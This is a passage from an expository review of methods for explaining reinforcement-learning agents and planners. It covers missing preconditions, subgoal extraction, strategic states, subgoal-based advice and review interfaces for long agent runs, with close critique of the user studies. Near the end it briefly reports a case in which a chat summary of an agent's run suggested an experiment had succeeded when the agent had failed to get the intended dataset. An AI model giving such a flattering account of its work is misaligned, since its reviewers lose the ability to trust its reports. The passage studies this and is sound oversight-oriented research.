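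In the experiments, the calculation treated concepts as independent, although many of the students' concepts weren't. It also assumes that irrelevant concepts are equally common in states where the action succeeds and in other states. The researchers measured a difference of at most 0.018 in one Sokoban version. The corresponding assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences of up to about 0.11.

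With less accurate classifiers, the search sometimes crossed off the true precondition and ended with an empty list. The researchers therefore used a version in their experiments that lowers a concept's probability each time the concept appears to be absent, and drops the concept only once its probability falls below 0.01.

In the precondition search, an empty list also signals that the vocabulary is too small. Without "has the key", the successful unlocking in the earlier example would have eliminated every candidate. The cost search detects a gap when it has tried sets as large as the whole vocabulary and the total is still too low, as with the 9 in the table. Neither check is fully reliable. A classifier error can empty the list even if the right concept is in the vocabulary. And if a stand-in such as "the key's cell is empty" survives, the system won't detect that "has the key" is missing.

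### Tests on two games

The researchers tested the searches on seven user plans. Four were for Montezuma's Revenge, including one that walks left into a skull instead of jumping over it. The other three were for different versions of Sokoban. In one, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box. In another, pushing the box with the switch off costs 10 instead of 1. In the third, pushing it from certain pink cells costs 10.

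The searches found the correct explanation every time, with at most 500 samples for the Montezuma plans and 750 for Sokoban. The average confidence for the two cost explanations was 0.9996 and 0.998. The lowest confidence was 0.511, for a Montezuma plan whose missing precondition was true in most states. The search still chose correctly because it had eliminated all the other candidates after about 100 samples, so the choice depended on the right concept being on the list. The paper's appendix gives a mean of 0.5044 for the three plans on the game's first screen, which is lower than the reported minimum. Sreedharan and colleagues reported the same mean in 2020, so it probably comes from an earlier run.

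The researchers played the games themselves to produce both the user plans and the plans used for comparison. The tests therefore show that the method can recover facts about a game, but they didn't involve explaining a trained agent's choices.

In a preference study, participants chose between the method's explanation and a simpler one. For failed plans, the simpler explanation gave only the failed action and the state it failed in, and 19 of 20 people preferred to be told the missing precondition. For costly plans, the simpler explanation listed the exact cost of each action, and 16 of 20 preferred the explanation in terms of concepts. However, the appendix and the 2020 version both give this second figure as 14 of 20. The difference matters because a two-sided binomial test gives p = 0.01 for 16 of 20 and p = 0.12 for 14 of 20. Participants rated the completeness of the explanations they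 chose at 3.5 out of 5 for failures and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted to know more, such as which actions were possible in the state where the plan failed.

### The comparison with saliency maps

The 2022 version of *Bridging the Gap* also measures whether the explanations help people perform a task. Graduate students played the Sokoban variant in which the box won't move until the switch is on. They had three minutes, and the fastest could earn a bonus. Before playing, everyone learned five concepts and took a quiz on them. When a player tried an action whose precondition wasn't met, the game showed an explanation and restarted.

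One group saw the missing precondition stated in words, and the other saw a saliency map. To make the map, the researchers trained a separate agent on the game and applied a variant of a 2018 method by Greydanus and colleagues. They told the second group that the highlighted areas were where an AI agent would focus in that state. These areas always included the switch.

The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 because the participants had not reported looking at the explanation.

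| | Missing precondition | Saliency map | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 25 | |
| Average time (seconds) | 43.8 ± 12.6 | 134.2 ± 61.7 | 0.021 |
| Average number of steps | 35.9 ± 9.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 | 0.038 |

The group with saliency maps took three times as long and about one and a half times as many steps. The step counts are probably the better guide to the size of the effect, because a few very slow players may account for much of the gap in time. The appendix describes the ± figures as 95% confidence intervals, which for 25 people implies a standard deviation of around 150 seconds in the saliency group. The standard deviation couldn't be that large if everyone had finished within the three-minute limit, so some players must have gone well over it.

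The comparison was uneven because the two explanations differed in content as well as format. The text stated what had to be true before the box would move, which came close to telling players to turn on the switch. The saliency map showed where an AI would look, so players had to work out for themselves that the switch mattered and what to do with it. Saliency maps aren't designed to explain why an action failed. The researchers chose one because they knew of no other method that could produce an explanation here without extra knowledge about the task. But their own method did have extra knowledge, because it was given a list of concepts and labelled examples of each.

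Other conditions could have separated the effects of content and format. For example, one group could have read a sentence stating that an AI would focus on the switch, and another could have seen a picture of the switch marked as a requirement. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the maps helped, hurt or made no difference. Excluding people after they had played adds some uncertainty, because the paper doesn't break down the 12 discarded responses by group.

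The study is still stronger evidence of usefulness than the preference ratings, because it measured what people could do. It suggests that telling people which precondition they missed helps them more than showing them a map of an agent's attention. It didn't test whether either explanation helped them understand or predict an agent.

### Correcting the user's model of the task

A user who proposes a plan that fails or costs more than the agent's probably has something wrong about the task. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains the agent's plan by correcting the user's beliefs. It uses two planning models, the agent's own and one representing what the user believes about the agent's task. Each lists the preconditions, effects and costs of the actions. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the agent's plan optimal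 in that model too, and the aim is usually to find the smallest such set.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a robot that must carry a block to another place. Before driving, it must tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this will wonder why the robot doesn't just pick up the block and go. The shortest explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because no step seems to lower it. A longer explanation avoids this by stating that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it. The plan then remains optimal whatever else the user learns about the robot's model.

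In the locked-door world, a user might know about neither the lock nor the mud. In that user's model, going straight through the door (plan A) costs 7, going round by the gap (plan B) costs 9, and the agent's plan costs 11. An explanation would have to correct both beliefs to make the agent's plan optimal in the user's model, since correcting only one leaves a lower-cost route. If the user names one of these plans as the foil, the explanation needs only one correction, the lock for plan A or the mud for plan B.

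*Bridging the Gap* uses a special case of model reconciliation in which the user's model is empty, so it doesn't have to find out what the user believes, which is often the hardest part. But the explanation can't leave out what the user already knows. Someone who knows the cost of mud but has miscounted the muddy cells would get the same explanation as someone who doesn't know about the mud.

Users may also have only part of a plan in mind. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) lets them enter a few actions and the order in which they should happen. Many complete plans could contain those actions, and the system has to rule out all of them. It adds the user's actions to the planning problem as requirements, then searches for a small set of corrections to the user's model that leaves the problem with no solution. For example, a user might ask for any plan in which the agent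 unlocks the door before picking up the key. The correction that unlocking requires the key rules out every such plan. If the user only asks for a route through the gap, a valid plan exists, so the system gives the difference in cost and lets the user insist on that route or ask for a further explanation.

RADAR-X also uses the partial plan to infer what the user wants. In its test scenario, a fire chief wants to deploy both small and big engines, post on social media and address the press. The two kinds of engine can't be deployed together, and posting on social media rules out the press briefing. The system can revise its plan to keep as many of the requested actions as possible. It can also show the chief each set of conflicting actions and ask which to drop, or list the largest combinations that would work. In this scenario, finding the explanation took 51 seconds, and finding either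 the conflicts or the workable combinations took about 30 seconds.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people want contrastive explanations. Of 35 students who saw a plan that appeared invalid to them, 32 asked for an explanation. Twelve asked why the system hadn't suggested the plan they had chosen, and 20 asked why it had suggested its own plan over all others. The students had little at stake and had been prompted to form an expectation, so experts planning a real mission may split differently. Of those who got the explanation in two parts, starting with their own plan, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who got everything at once. But the students chose which question to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

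RADAR-X needs a planning model of the task and assumes that the user's model is already known. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually comes with neither, so *Bridging the Gap* has to recover preconditions and costs by sampling.

### Collecting the concepts

When the vocabulary is too small, the system must get a new concept from the user. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest in their book that the system could show the user two states, one in which the action failed and one in which it worked, and ask for something that is true only in the second. It would then show more states in which the action worked, to check that the concept is true in all of them. Choosing states that resemble the failure would leave fewer differences for the user to consider. This approach can work only if the user already knows the relevant concept but has overlooked it. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of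 no general method for teaching users new concepts.

Each new concept also needs labelled examples, and random sampling finds few positive ones if the concept is rare. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, reduce the work by using a causal link to a concept the system already knows. If it knows "door open" but not "has the key", the user can tell it that the agent must have the key before the door opens. States just before the door opens, and states a few moves away from those, are then likely to be positive examples. The user confirms or corrects these suggestions, and the new concept joins a vocabulary shared with later users. Soni and colleagues developed this to let users tell an agent which situations to avoid, but an explanation system needs the same kind of concept classifier.

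Other researchers build the concepts into the agent. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, train a policy that first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then chooses its action from those predictions alone. This ties the concepts to the agent's decisions much more closely than adding classifiers afterwards does, although the step from concepts to actions is still a neural network. The method collects labels only where several concept predictors disagree, in rounds as the agent reaches new parts of the task. It needed 500 labels or fewer in three environments, one of which was a locked-door puzzle with 12 concepts, and 5,000 or fewer in two Atari games, without losing performance. OpenAI's GPT-4o could replace the human labellers in only some of the environments.

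Later work relies more on pretrained models. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to derive visual concepts from a written description of the task. Because the model's labels may be wrong, the agent learns to reproduce them during training instead of acting on them directly. This is meant to guide the agent towards relevant objects, and a robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of attempts at a real task. *GRAIL* (2026) uses language models to write general definitions of spatial concepts and trains the agent's own versions to match them. Without such a reference, an agent could learn "left" and "right" the wrong way round and still earn its reward, which would make explanations in those terms misleading.

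These methods reduce the labelling needed, but the concepts come from a model's description of the task and may not be the ones a particular user has in mind. General definitions should work well for relations such as "left of", which most people describe in the same way. People's own concepts can be harder to define. In the Sokoban survey, for example, the researchers dropped four of the students' suggestions because their meaning was unclear.

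## Finding the steps that a user's plan leaves out

*Bridging the Gap* starts from the action at which a user's plan fails, and it needs concepts that people have defined and labelled. Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, start from the agent's own route instead. Their method looks for steps on that route that the agent keeps returning to after being pushed off course, and treats them as subgoals. It then simulates the user's plan and gives the first subgoal the plan misses as the explanation. Nobody has to define or label concepts, because the system can show a subgoal as a picture of the agent before and after one action.

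### Scoring the states on the agent's route

The agent learns a world model alongside its policy. To score a state s on the agent's best route, the method places a simulated agent there, makes it take a set number of random actions, and then lets it follow its policy π. The trial ends when the agent either comes back to s or reaches the goal. The importance of s is the share of trials in which it comes back:

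I(s, π) = (trials that return to s) / (all trials)

Each random action must change the state without ending the episode. The agent also may not take its usual action at s, since it would then continue along its route.

Sakai and colleagues interpret this score as an average causal effect, a measure of how much an intervention changes the probability of an outcome. The intervention here is a switch called "allow". Setting it to 1 lets the agent take its usual action at s, and setting it to 0 forbids that action:

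ACE = P(goal | do(allow = 1)) − P(goal | do(allow = 0)) = 1 − P(goal | do(allow = 0))

The first probability is 1 because the trained agent always reaches the goal if nothing stops it. With the switch at 0, an agent that returns to s gets stuck because its policy selects the banned action there. The share of trials that return to s therefore estimates how often the ban would keep the agent from the goal.

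A state and the action taken there, (s_t, a_t), form a subgoal if the state's score is above a threshold ε and the next state's score is below it, so that I(s_t) > ε and I(s_{t+1}) < ε. Sakai and colleagues set ε to the average score along the route and give the goal a score of zero. Almost any route will therefore have at least one subgoal, because some state must score above the average and the last one always scores below it. Even a walk across an empty room has one, although it might just be the final step to the goal.

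### Plan A and the open gap

Suppose each trial in the locked-door world begins with five random moves. Because five is odd, the agent can't end up back where it started. Suppose also that the only way from the key to the mud leads back past the start, so the first muddy cell is six moves from the key.

| State on the agent's route | After five random moves, the agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the key, without it | always goes back for the key | 1 |
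| Halfway to the door, with the key | heads for the door, often by another path | low |
| At the locked door, with the key | always goes back to unlock it | 1 |

The score drops once the agent has the key and again once it is through the door, so both steps become subgoals. The method then runs plan A through the world model. The simulated agent stops at the door without the key, so the plan misses both subgoals. The method gives picking up the key as the explanation because that step comes first on the agent's route. This explanation is correct, but unlike one that names the missing precondition, it leaves the user to work out what the key is for.

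The open gap doesn't affect the key's score in this example. Five random moves never take the agent as far as the mud, so it always turns back for the key, even though it could reach the goal through the gap. With seven random moves, a few trials would end in the second muddy cell. From there the agent's policy continues through the gap without returning to the key, so the key's score would fall below 1. The score would fall after fewer random moves if the penalty for moving into mud were 2 instead of 3. From the start, the agent would still fetch the key, because that route would have a total penalty of 11, against 12 through the gap. But from the edge of the mud, five moves from the key, the total penalty would be 11 for continuing through the gap and 12 for turning back.

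Sakai and colleagues define importance as the difficulty of finding another way to the goal. The score measures only how often this particular policy comes back after a push of a particular length, so a score of 1 doesn't mean that there is no other way.

The method is designed for plans that fail, and it would mislead a user who asked about plan B. In that plan the agent never picks up the key, so the explanation would again be the missing key, with no mention of the mud. But the agent doesn't need the key to go through the gap. Because each state records whether the agent has the key, even reaching the goal without it would count as a missed subgoal.

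Sakai and colleagues suggest a different score for environments where the agent can't easily turn back. On a highway, for example, random actions may carry a car past its exit, so every state scores low, including the exits where the choice matters. They propose comparing the agent's expected reward when it may take its usual action with its expected reward when it may not. An agent at the key is 7 moves from the goal if it can pick the key up. Otherwise it has to walk 4 moves back to the start and take the muddy route, for a total of 19, so the key would score 12. This version would include the gap as an alternative with a penalty, regardless of the number of random moves.

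### Testing the subgoals on a grid

The experiments used a small grid world in which the agent takes a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. The agent's best route had 20 steps, counting turns. Importance was high when the agent got the key (around step 7), passed through the door (steps 14 to 16) and reached the goal (step 20). The method extracted these three events as the subgoals. The researchers then gave the method a plan from a questioner who had the door's location wrong. The first subgoal this plan missed was passing through the door, so the method gave that as the explanation.

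To test whether the subgoals were useful, Sakai and colleagues trained new agents on the same grid and gave them a bonus of up to 0.5 for reaching each of two steps. In one condition, the steps were the derived subgoals, the key and the door. In the other conditions, they were random steps from the best route. The researchers compared how many episodes the agents needed to learn the best route, averaged over ten training runs. Agents with the derived subgoals learned significantly faster than agents with two random steps that were not derived subgoals. When one of the random steps was also a derived subgoal, the difference was not significant.

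Sakai and colleagues infer that the derived pair was the best of those tested. The results don't establish this, because they are equally consistent with one good subgoal being enough, and ten runs per condition could easily miss a moderate difference. A second test gives better evidence on whether one is enough. Going from no subgoals to one made a significant difference, as did going from one to two, but adding more did not. The researchers conclude that two is the minimum needed to understand the route. However, both tests measured how quickly a program learns one maze, which is quite different from what a person needs to understand an agent.

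### What participants thought of them

Sixty people aged 16 to 54 took part in two further experiments. In the first, they saw the agent's starting position but not the key or the door. They then saw the agent's whole route, only its subgoals, or randomly chosen steps. Each person saw all three kinds of explanation, in different mazes, and rated how well they could predict the route, how succinct the explanation was and how good it was overall.

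Participants rated the subgoals above the random steps on all three questions and found the subgoals more succinct than the whole route. But the overall rating correlated strongly with being able to predict the route (r = 0.74) and almost not at all with succinctness (r = 0.08). Succinctness mattered only to people who felt they could predict the route. On average, they gave an overall rating of 4.07 out of 5 to explanations they found succinct and 3.23 to the rest. Subgoals averaged only 3.38 for predicting the route. Sakai and colleagues recommend showing the whole route to anyone who wants to understand all of it.

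The second experiment tested explanations of the agent's next action. Participants saw either all the subgoals a plan had missed or only the first. Both versions scored above 4 for making the reason clear, and the only significant difference was in succinctness. Opinions varied more about the version with a single subgoal. Some were satisfied to learn that the agent needed the key, but others wanted to know what would happen next.

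Like the pilot by van der Waa and colleagues, these experiments collected only opinions. The researchers also told participants beforehand that the agent must pick up the key and go through the door to reach the goal. The subgoals could therefore show participants where the key and the door were, but not that the agent needed them. Someone with plan A in mind does not know that the agent needs the key and the door, so the study did not test the case in which the method should help most.

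### Strategic states

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, derive subgoals from the policy alone, without a user's plan. They first find the most likely path between each pair of states. They treat the states as points in a network and give the link from s to s′ a length of −log f(s, s′), where f(s, s′) is the probability that the policy takes the agent from s to s′ in one step. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely one.

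The next step sorts the states into groups called meta-states. States belong together if the policy is likely to lead from one to another. The sorting also uses a count, C(s, Φ), of the most likely paths that start elsewhere in group Φ, pass through s and end outside the group. A high count pulls s into the group. Within each group, the method then picks the strategic states g₁, g₂, … that maximise

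Σ C(g_i, Φ) − λ Σ closeness(g_i, g_j)

Two states have high closeness when the policy is likely to lead from one to the other, and λ sets how much the method favours states that are far apart. The method adds one state at a time, which works well because each added state brings a smaller gain than the one before. In the group that contains the goal, the goal is the only strategic state.

In a grid of four connected rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the strategic states were the doorways. In the locked-door world, the key's cell would get a high count, because most paths to the goal from states without the key run through it. Paths that start in the mud go through the gap instead, so the gap lowers the key's count. The gap affects Sakai and colleagues' score only if the random moves reach far enough.

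Luss and colleagues tested whether people could identify a policy from its strategic states. They trained two agents on a small version of Pac-Man, one to eat the food and one to hunt the ghost. Participants saw 20 explanations, each of one agent or the other, and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear". Half showed groups of game positions with a strategic state highlighted. The other half came from VIPER, a method that imitates a policy with a decision tree, and showed the tree's rules as highlighted areas of the maze. The researchers received 37 responses and removed 5 that were probably duplicates.

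Participants identified the policy significantly more often with strategic states (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" for fewer than 5% of these explanations and for more than 25% of the VIPER ones. This is better evidence of usefulness than a rating, but it isn't clear that the strategic states caused the improvement. The explanations showed actual game positions, and participants may have been able to tell the agents apart just from how much food was gone and where Pac-Man was in relation to the ghost. A group that saw the same positions with nothing highlighted, or with random ones highlighted, would have shown whether the strategic states helped.

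### What the methods assume

Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that a poor world model gives the wrong scores even if the policy is good. The random actions are meant to take the agent away from its usual route, and a learned model is likely to be least accurate off that route. Luss and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can run the policy. When they applied it to Pong, they had no access to the opponent's policy, so they had to estimate the paths from simulated games.

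The method of Sakai and colleagues also assumes that the user and the agent describe the world with the same states and disagree only about which states lead to which. This assumption can fail because states in their grid include the direction the agent is facing. A user who planned to take the key from the left would miss the "get key" subgoal if the agent took it from below. In *Estimation of User's World Model Using Graph2vec*, Sakai and Nagai (2023) point out that in a similar grid the agent can take the key from three directions but can open the door from only one state. Having several states for taking the key probably also lowers its score, since an agent that goes back for the key may approach it from another side. The 2021 paper suggests using a coarser world model, in which taking the key from any side is the same action.

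Another requirement is knowing the exact sequence of actions the user had in mind. Sakai and Nagai instead try to infer the user's beliefs from objections such as "in this state, the agent should take the key". Their system compares the objection with a set of known mazes that have the key and the door in different places. In 35 of 100 trials, it ranked first the maze that fitted the objection with the fewest changes, compared with 6 for a random ranking. The agent and the user still have to share the same states.

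Both approaches to finding subgoals become slow when there are many states. Sakai and colleagues run repeated trials for every state on the route, though these can run in parallel. *StateMask* (Cheng et al., 2023) instead trains a second network to identify the steps where a random action can replace the agent's action without lowering the agent's performance. The remaining steps are the critical ones.

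Luss and colleagues keep their calculation manageable in larger games by including only states within a few moves of the current one. This limit affects the answer somewhat. In their Pac-Man game, looking six moves ahead instead of three shifted Pac-Man's position in the main strategic state by 1.14 cells on average. The paper calls this a measure of faithfulness, but it measures stability, because it compares explanations with each other rather than with anything in the agent.

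### The agent's subgoals or the maze's

Some subgoals are properties of the environment. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for breaking long tasks into parts, defines a bottleneck as a small region of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region. Its examples include a doorway and a key. If the only way to the goal is through a locked door, every successful agent has to get the key. The need for the key is then a fact about the maze, just as a missing precondition is. The training test is consistent with this, since subgoals taken from one agent's route helped other agents learn.

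Luss and colleagues stress that strategic states, unlike bottlenecks, depend on the policy. Their two Pac-Man agents support this, because they had different strategic states in the same maze. The importance score also depends on the policy, since the agent's choices determine whether it comes back. However, both methods only record where the policy leads. An agent that had learned to visit the key's corner would return there after random moves just as reliably as one that had learned to fetch the key. The random moves change the agent's position but not the key's, so both agents would get the same subgoals.

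Two agents can even have identical policies for different reasons. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) shows this with an example in which each agent chooses between options A and B twice. Option A gives both agents a reward of 1 each time. Option B gives the first agent 0.5 at the first choice and 2.5 at the second, so that agent accepts a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Option B gives the second agent 1.5 each time. Both agents choose B twice, but if the later reward from B became unavailable, only the first agent would change its earlier choice.

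Hüyük and Doshi-Velez turn this into a score, the drop in the probability of an earlier decision when a later one is ruled out. In the locked-door world, an agent that knew the door was blocked would use the gap instead. The probability of fetching the key would fall from 1 to 0, giving a score of 1, which is good evidence that the agent fetches the key to use the door. The score can miss a link if the key also opens a second door, because blocking one door leaves the other as a reason to fetch the key. It also requires an agent that replans when the situation changes. A trained network might have to be retrained with the door blocked, and the score would then describe a new agent.

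A step can also become something the agent pursues for its own sake. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. The step "get key" would describe this agent's behaviour correctly, but the explanation "it needs the key to open a chest" would be false for half the keys.

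In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a weaker attraction in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which they prompted to walk through text versions of similar mazes. The model picked up the key in all 100 runs when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They could not have detected this attraction with the door in place, because a model without it would also have picked up the key to open the door.

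Reading and altering a network's internal activity gives stronger evidence that a plan belongs to the agent. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent that had no explicit world model. They trained simple classifiers to read from its internal activity which squares it would step on later and which way it would push the boxes. They then altered that activity to represent a longer route than the one the agent normally chose. Altering the last layer made the agent walk the longer route in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Similar changes in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The agent's behaviour therefore depended on the plan the researchers had read. A comparable test for "get key" would require finding the key in the network's activity, changing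 what the network represents about it, and checking whether the agent still went to the corner.

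## Naming the subgoal that an action serves

A system with defined subgoals can name the one that each recommended action serves. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) tested whether this helps people carry out a task, even when some recommendations are wrong. Participants played a restaurant game in which an assistant recommended their next action, and some also saw which meal the action was for. The meals were the subgoals, and the researchers set them in advance, whereas the methods in the previous section compute subgoals from a trained agent's behaviour.

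### One action, explained three ways

One of the assistant's recommendations is to chop a tomato. Suppose that chopped tomato can go into a salad, a burger or a soup, and that the player is working on the salad. The explanations might then look like this:

| Type of advice | What the player sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | Chop the tomato. |
| With a causal-link explanation | Chop the tomato, so that you can add it to the salad, the burger or the soup. |
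| With a subgoal-based explanation | Chop the tomato, to make the salad. |

The causal-link explanation correctly lists everything the action makes possible, but the player still has to work out which item matters now. The subgoal-based explanation gives only the meal the assistant is working towards.

A causal link, a concept from planning research, connects a step s to a later step s′ when s makes a precondition of s′ true. At the locked door, picking up the key makes "has the key" true, which the agent needs for unlocking the door. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, chain such links into a proof that a step is necessary. A step counts as necessary if it achieves part of the goal or supplies a precondition of another necessary step. In their example, a phone user opens the photo album to select a picture, and selects the picture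 to send it by email.

The proof can also refer to larger tasks. For example, pressing the email button is part of sending the picture, which the user asked for. The original method could therefore already give something close to a subgoal, whereas the causal-link explanations in the restaurant game listed only what an action enabled. Any advantage for subgoal explanations in that game is therefore an advantage over a simpler version of the method.

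A step is "necessary" here if removing it would break the agent's plan, though a different plan might not need it. A proof could show that the agent at the locked door needs the key for its own plan, but that would not answer a user's question about plan B.

Most steps also have many valid proofs. Seegebarth and colleagues ran their program on a plan with 26 basic steps and 21 larger tasks, allowing two seconds for each. It found 961 explanations per step on average, and 8,147 for one step before time ran out. Steps early in a plan tend to have the most, because many chains lead from them to the goal. The researchers left the problem of choosing one explanation to later work. Naming the meal is a simple way to choose, since it gives the subgoal at the end of the chain and leaves out the links in between.

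### A planner that already has subgoals

The restaurant assistant is a planner, not a policy trained with reinforcement learning. It searches for a sequence of actions using a model written in PDDL, a standard language for specifying each action's preconditions and effects. When the assistant works correctly, the meal it names is the one it was planning for, so the explanation is faithful by design.

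A learned policy offers no such guarantee, as the agent that learned only to visit the key's corner shows. The study therefore tests whether a subgoal helps people when the system really has one. It provides no evidence that anyone can find the right subgoal for a trained agent.

The same three researchers later applied a related idea to reinforcement learning in *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), which trains a model to match pairs of states and actions with explanations written in terms of higher-level concepts. The model helps to set extra rewards for the agent during training and afterwards supplies explanations to users. In the board game Connect 4 and the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, the agents learned faster and the explanations significantly improved people's performance. The extra rewards encourage the agent to act in line with the concepts, which ties its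 behaviour to them more closely than labelling a finished agent would.

### The restaurant study

Das and colleagues recruited 120 people and kept the data from 105, in seven groups of 15. The groups differed in the kind of help they got and whether it was reliable. When it was unreliable, about 15% of the recommendations were wrong. Everyone played the last game without help, which showed how well they could manage if the assistant became unavailable.

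Naming the meal made people more likely to follow good recommendations. Neither this measure nor how often people rejected bad recommendations is enough alone, because a player could score perfectly on the first by always obeying the assistant or on the second by always ignoring it. Subgoals also helped people reject bad recommendations, but the difference was significant in only one of the two games.

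The test for bad recommendations had little data. At a rate of 15%, a game with 40 recommendations would contain only about six bad ones. With 15 people per group, a simple comparison of two groups also needs a large difference, about one standard deviation, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant result in one game is therefore weak evidence that subgoals made no difference there, but the evidence that they help people catch errors comes mainly from the other game.

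People who saw subgoals also incurred lower costs in the game and did better in the last round, which they played without the assistant. One plausible reason is that the meals group the actions into recipes that players can reuse, while players have to memorise bare recommendations move by move. In a separate preference study, 20 people compared the explanations and favoured those with subgoals.

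An earlier experiment with a real-world task found no such benefit. For *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), Bercher, Biundo and colleagues had 59 people connect a television, an amplifier, a Blu-ray player and a satellite receiver by following an electronic assistant's instructions. Thirty of them also saw two explanations based on Seegebarth and colleagues' method. One explanation was that a step "served the goal to transmit the video signal" from the Blu-ray player to the television, followed by a trace of the signal through each cable. On average, participants rated their certainty that their setup would work at 4.50 out of 5 with explanations and 4.66 without, a difference that was not significant.

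Differences between the two studies may explain their seemingly conflicting results. The home-theatre instructions were always right, so explanations could not help participants spot bad recommendations. Almost everyone was already confident, and some participants were "certain" even though they had forgotten to connect some of the cables, so lower confidence might have been better for them. The explanations also appeared at fixed points, whether or not anyone wanted them, and Bercher and colleagues suspect that this annoyed or unsettled people. Unlike the restaurant study, the home-theatre study collected only opinions.

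### Why the meal can expose an error

Das and colleagues produced the bad recommendations by replacing the action the player needed now with one for a randomly chosen later meal, which the explanation then named. This matters because a player who is making a salad and is told to fry a patty for the burger can see that something is wrong without knowing either recipe. A player told only to fry the patty has to know that it doesn't belong in the salad. A causal-link explanation, such as "so that you can put it in the bun", gives a hint, but the player still has to connect the bun with the burger.

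In errors of this type, the action matches the meal and only the timing is wrong. Other errors would look different. The table continues the example of a player making a salad that needs chopped tomato.

| Recommendation and named meal | What is wrong | What the player is likely to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fry the patty, to make the burger | The action is for a later meal | Notice the mismatch and reject it |
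| Fry the patty, to make the salad | The action is wrong, and so is the reason | Accept it, unless they know the recipe |
| Chop the tomato, to make the burger | The action is right, but the named meal is wrong | Reject good advice |

Only the error in the first row resembles those in the study. In the second row, naming the current meal could do harm by making a bad action look relevant. In the third, the player would do better with no explanation. A planner that keeps track of its subgoals should rarely make these mistakes, but they are realistic for a system that guesses the subgoals of a learned policy. Explanations that always named the current meal would sound reasonable but never reveal a bad action.

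People can struggle with faulty explanations even when they expect them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants navigated with an assistant that sometimes suggested the opposite of the correct direction. The researchers had warned them, so anyone who recognised a bad suggestion could go the other way. Participants still did not always understand when or why the explanations were wrong. Some may also have ignored good suggestions because they hoped a more direct path would work.

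### The branches of a long run

Agents built on language models can work unattended for hours, and the person who reviews the result has to judge many decisions at once. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for reviewing such runs. Its agent, which uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the literature, proposes hypotheses and runs experiments. The system displays the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and opening it shows what the agent did and how the step was meant to advance the goal. This is close to a subgoal-based explanation, although the subgoals come from the agent during the run.

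The tree also has branches for directions the agent didn't take. Some are deferred, meaning they remain open for later, and others are ruled out, with a recorded reason. A user who wonders why the agent didn't pursue an idea may therefore find that foil already on the tree, but only if the agent considered it.

Fourteen researchers tried the system on questions from their own work. Each reviewed two runs, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. They also contained an average of 22 deferred and 6 ruled-out options.

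| Median rating | Atlas | Standard workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Could tell what the agent decided and why (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

Thirteen of the 14 participants favoured Atlas overall, and all 14 preferred it for understanding the agent's decisions. Atlas helped less with connecting the work to the research goal, which is the part most like naming a subgoal, and five people rated both systems equally. The standard workspace contained the same account of deferred and rejected options in its chat log, but participants often failed to find it. The layout of an explanation can therefore matter even if its content stays the same.

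The study has limited bearing on whether a stated purpose helps people catch bad decisions. Suh and colleagues did not plant errors in the runs or count the problems participants found, and they acknowledge that their ratings don't establish better verification. Atlas also differed from the standard workspace in more than the tree, since it offered six ways of arranging the papers and results. The closest thing to evidence comes from a follow-up in which six participants used Atlas for about a week. One had concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset.

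There is better evidence that seeing alternatives changes people's judgements. In *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, November 2026), 48 people estimated a relationship in a dataset before and after seeing an AI agent's analysis. One interface showed them a single defensible analysis with an extreme result, and the other showed three or nine defensible analyses with different results. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result, as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. Someone who started at 2, saw a result of 10 and ended at 8 would score 0.75. Showing the alternatives lowered this score by about 0.28, but it also added 138 seconds to the average review and made the task more mentally demanding.

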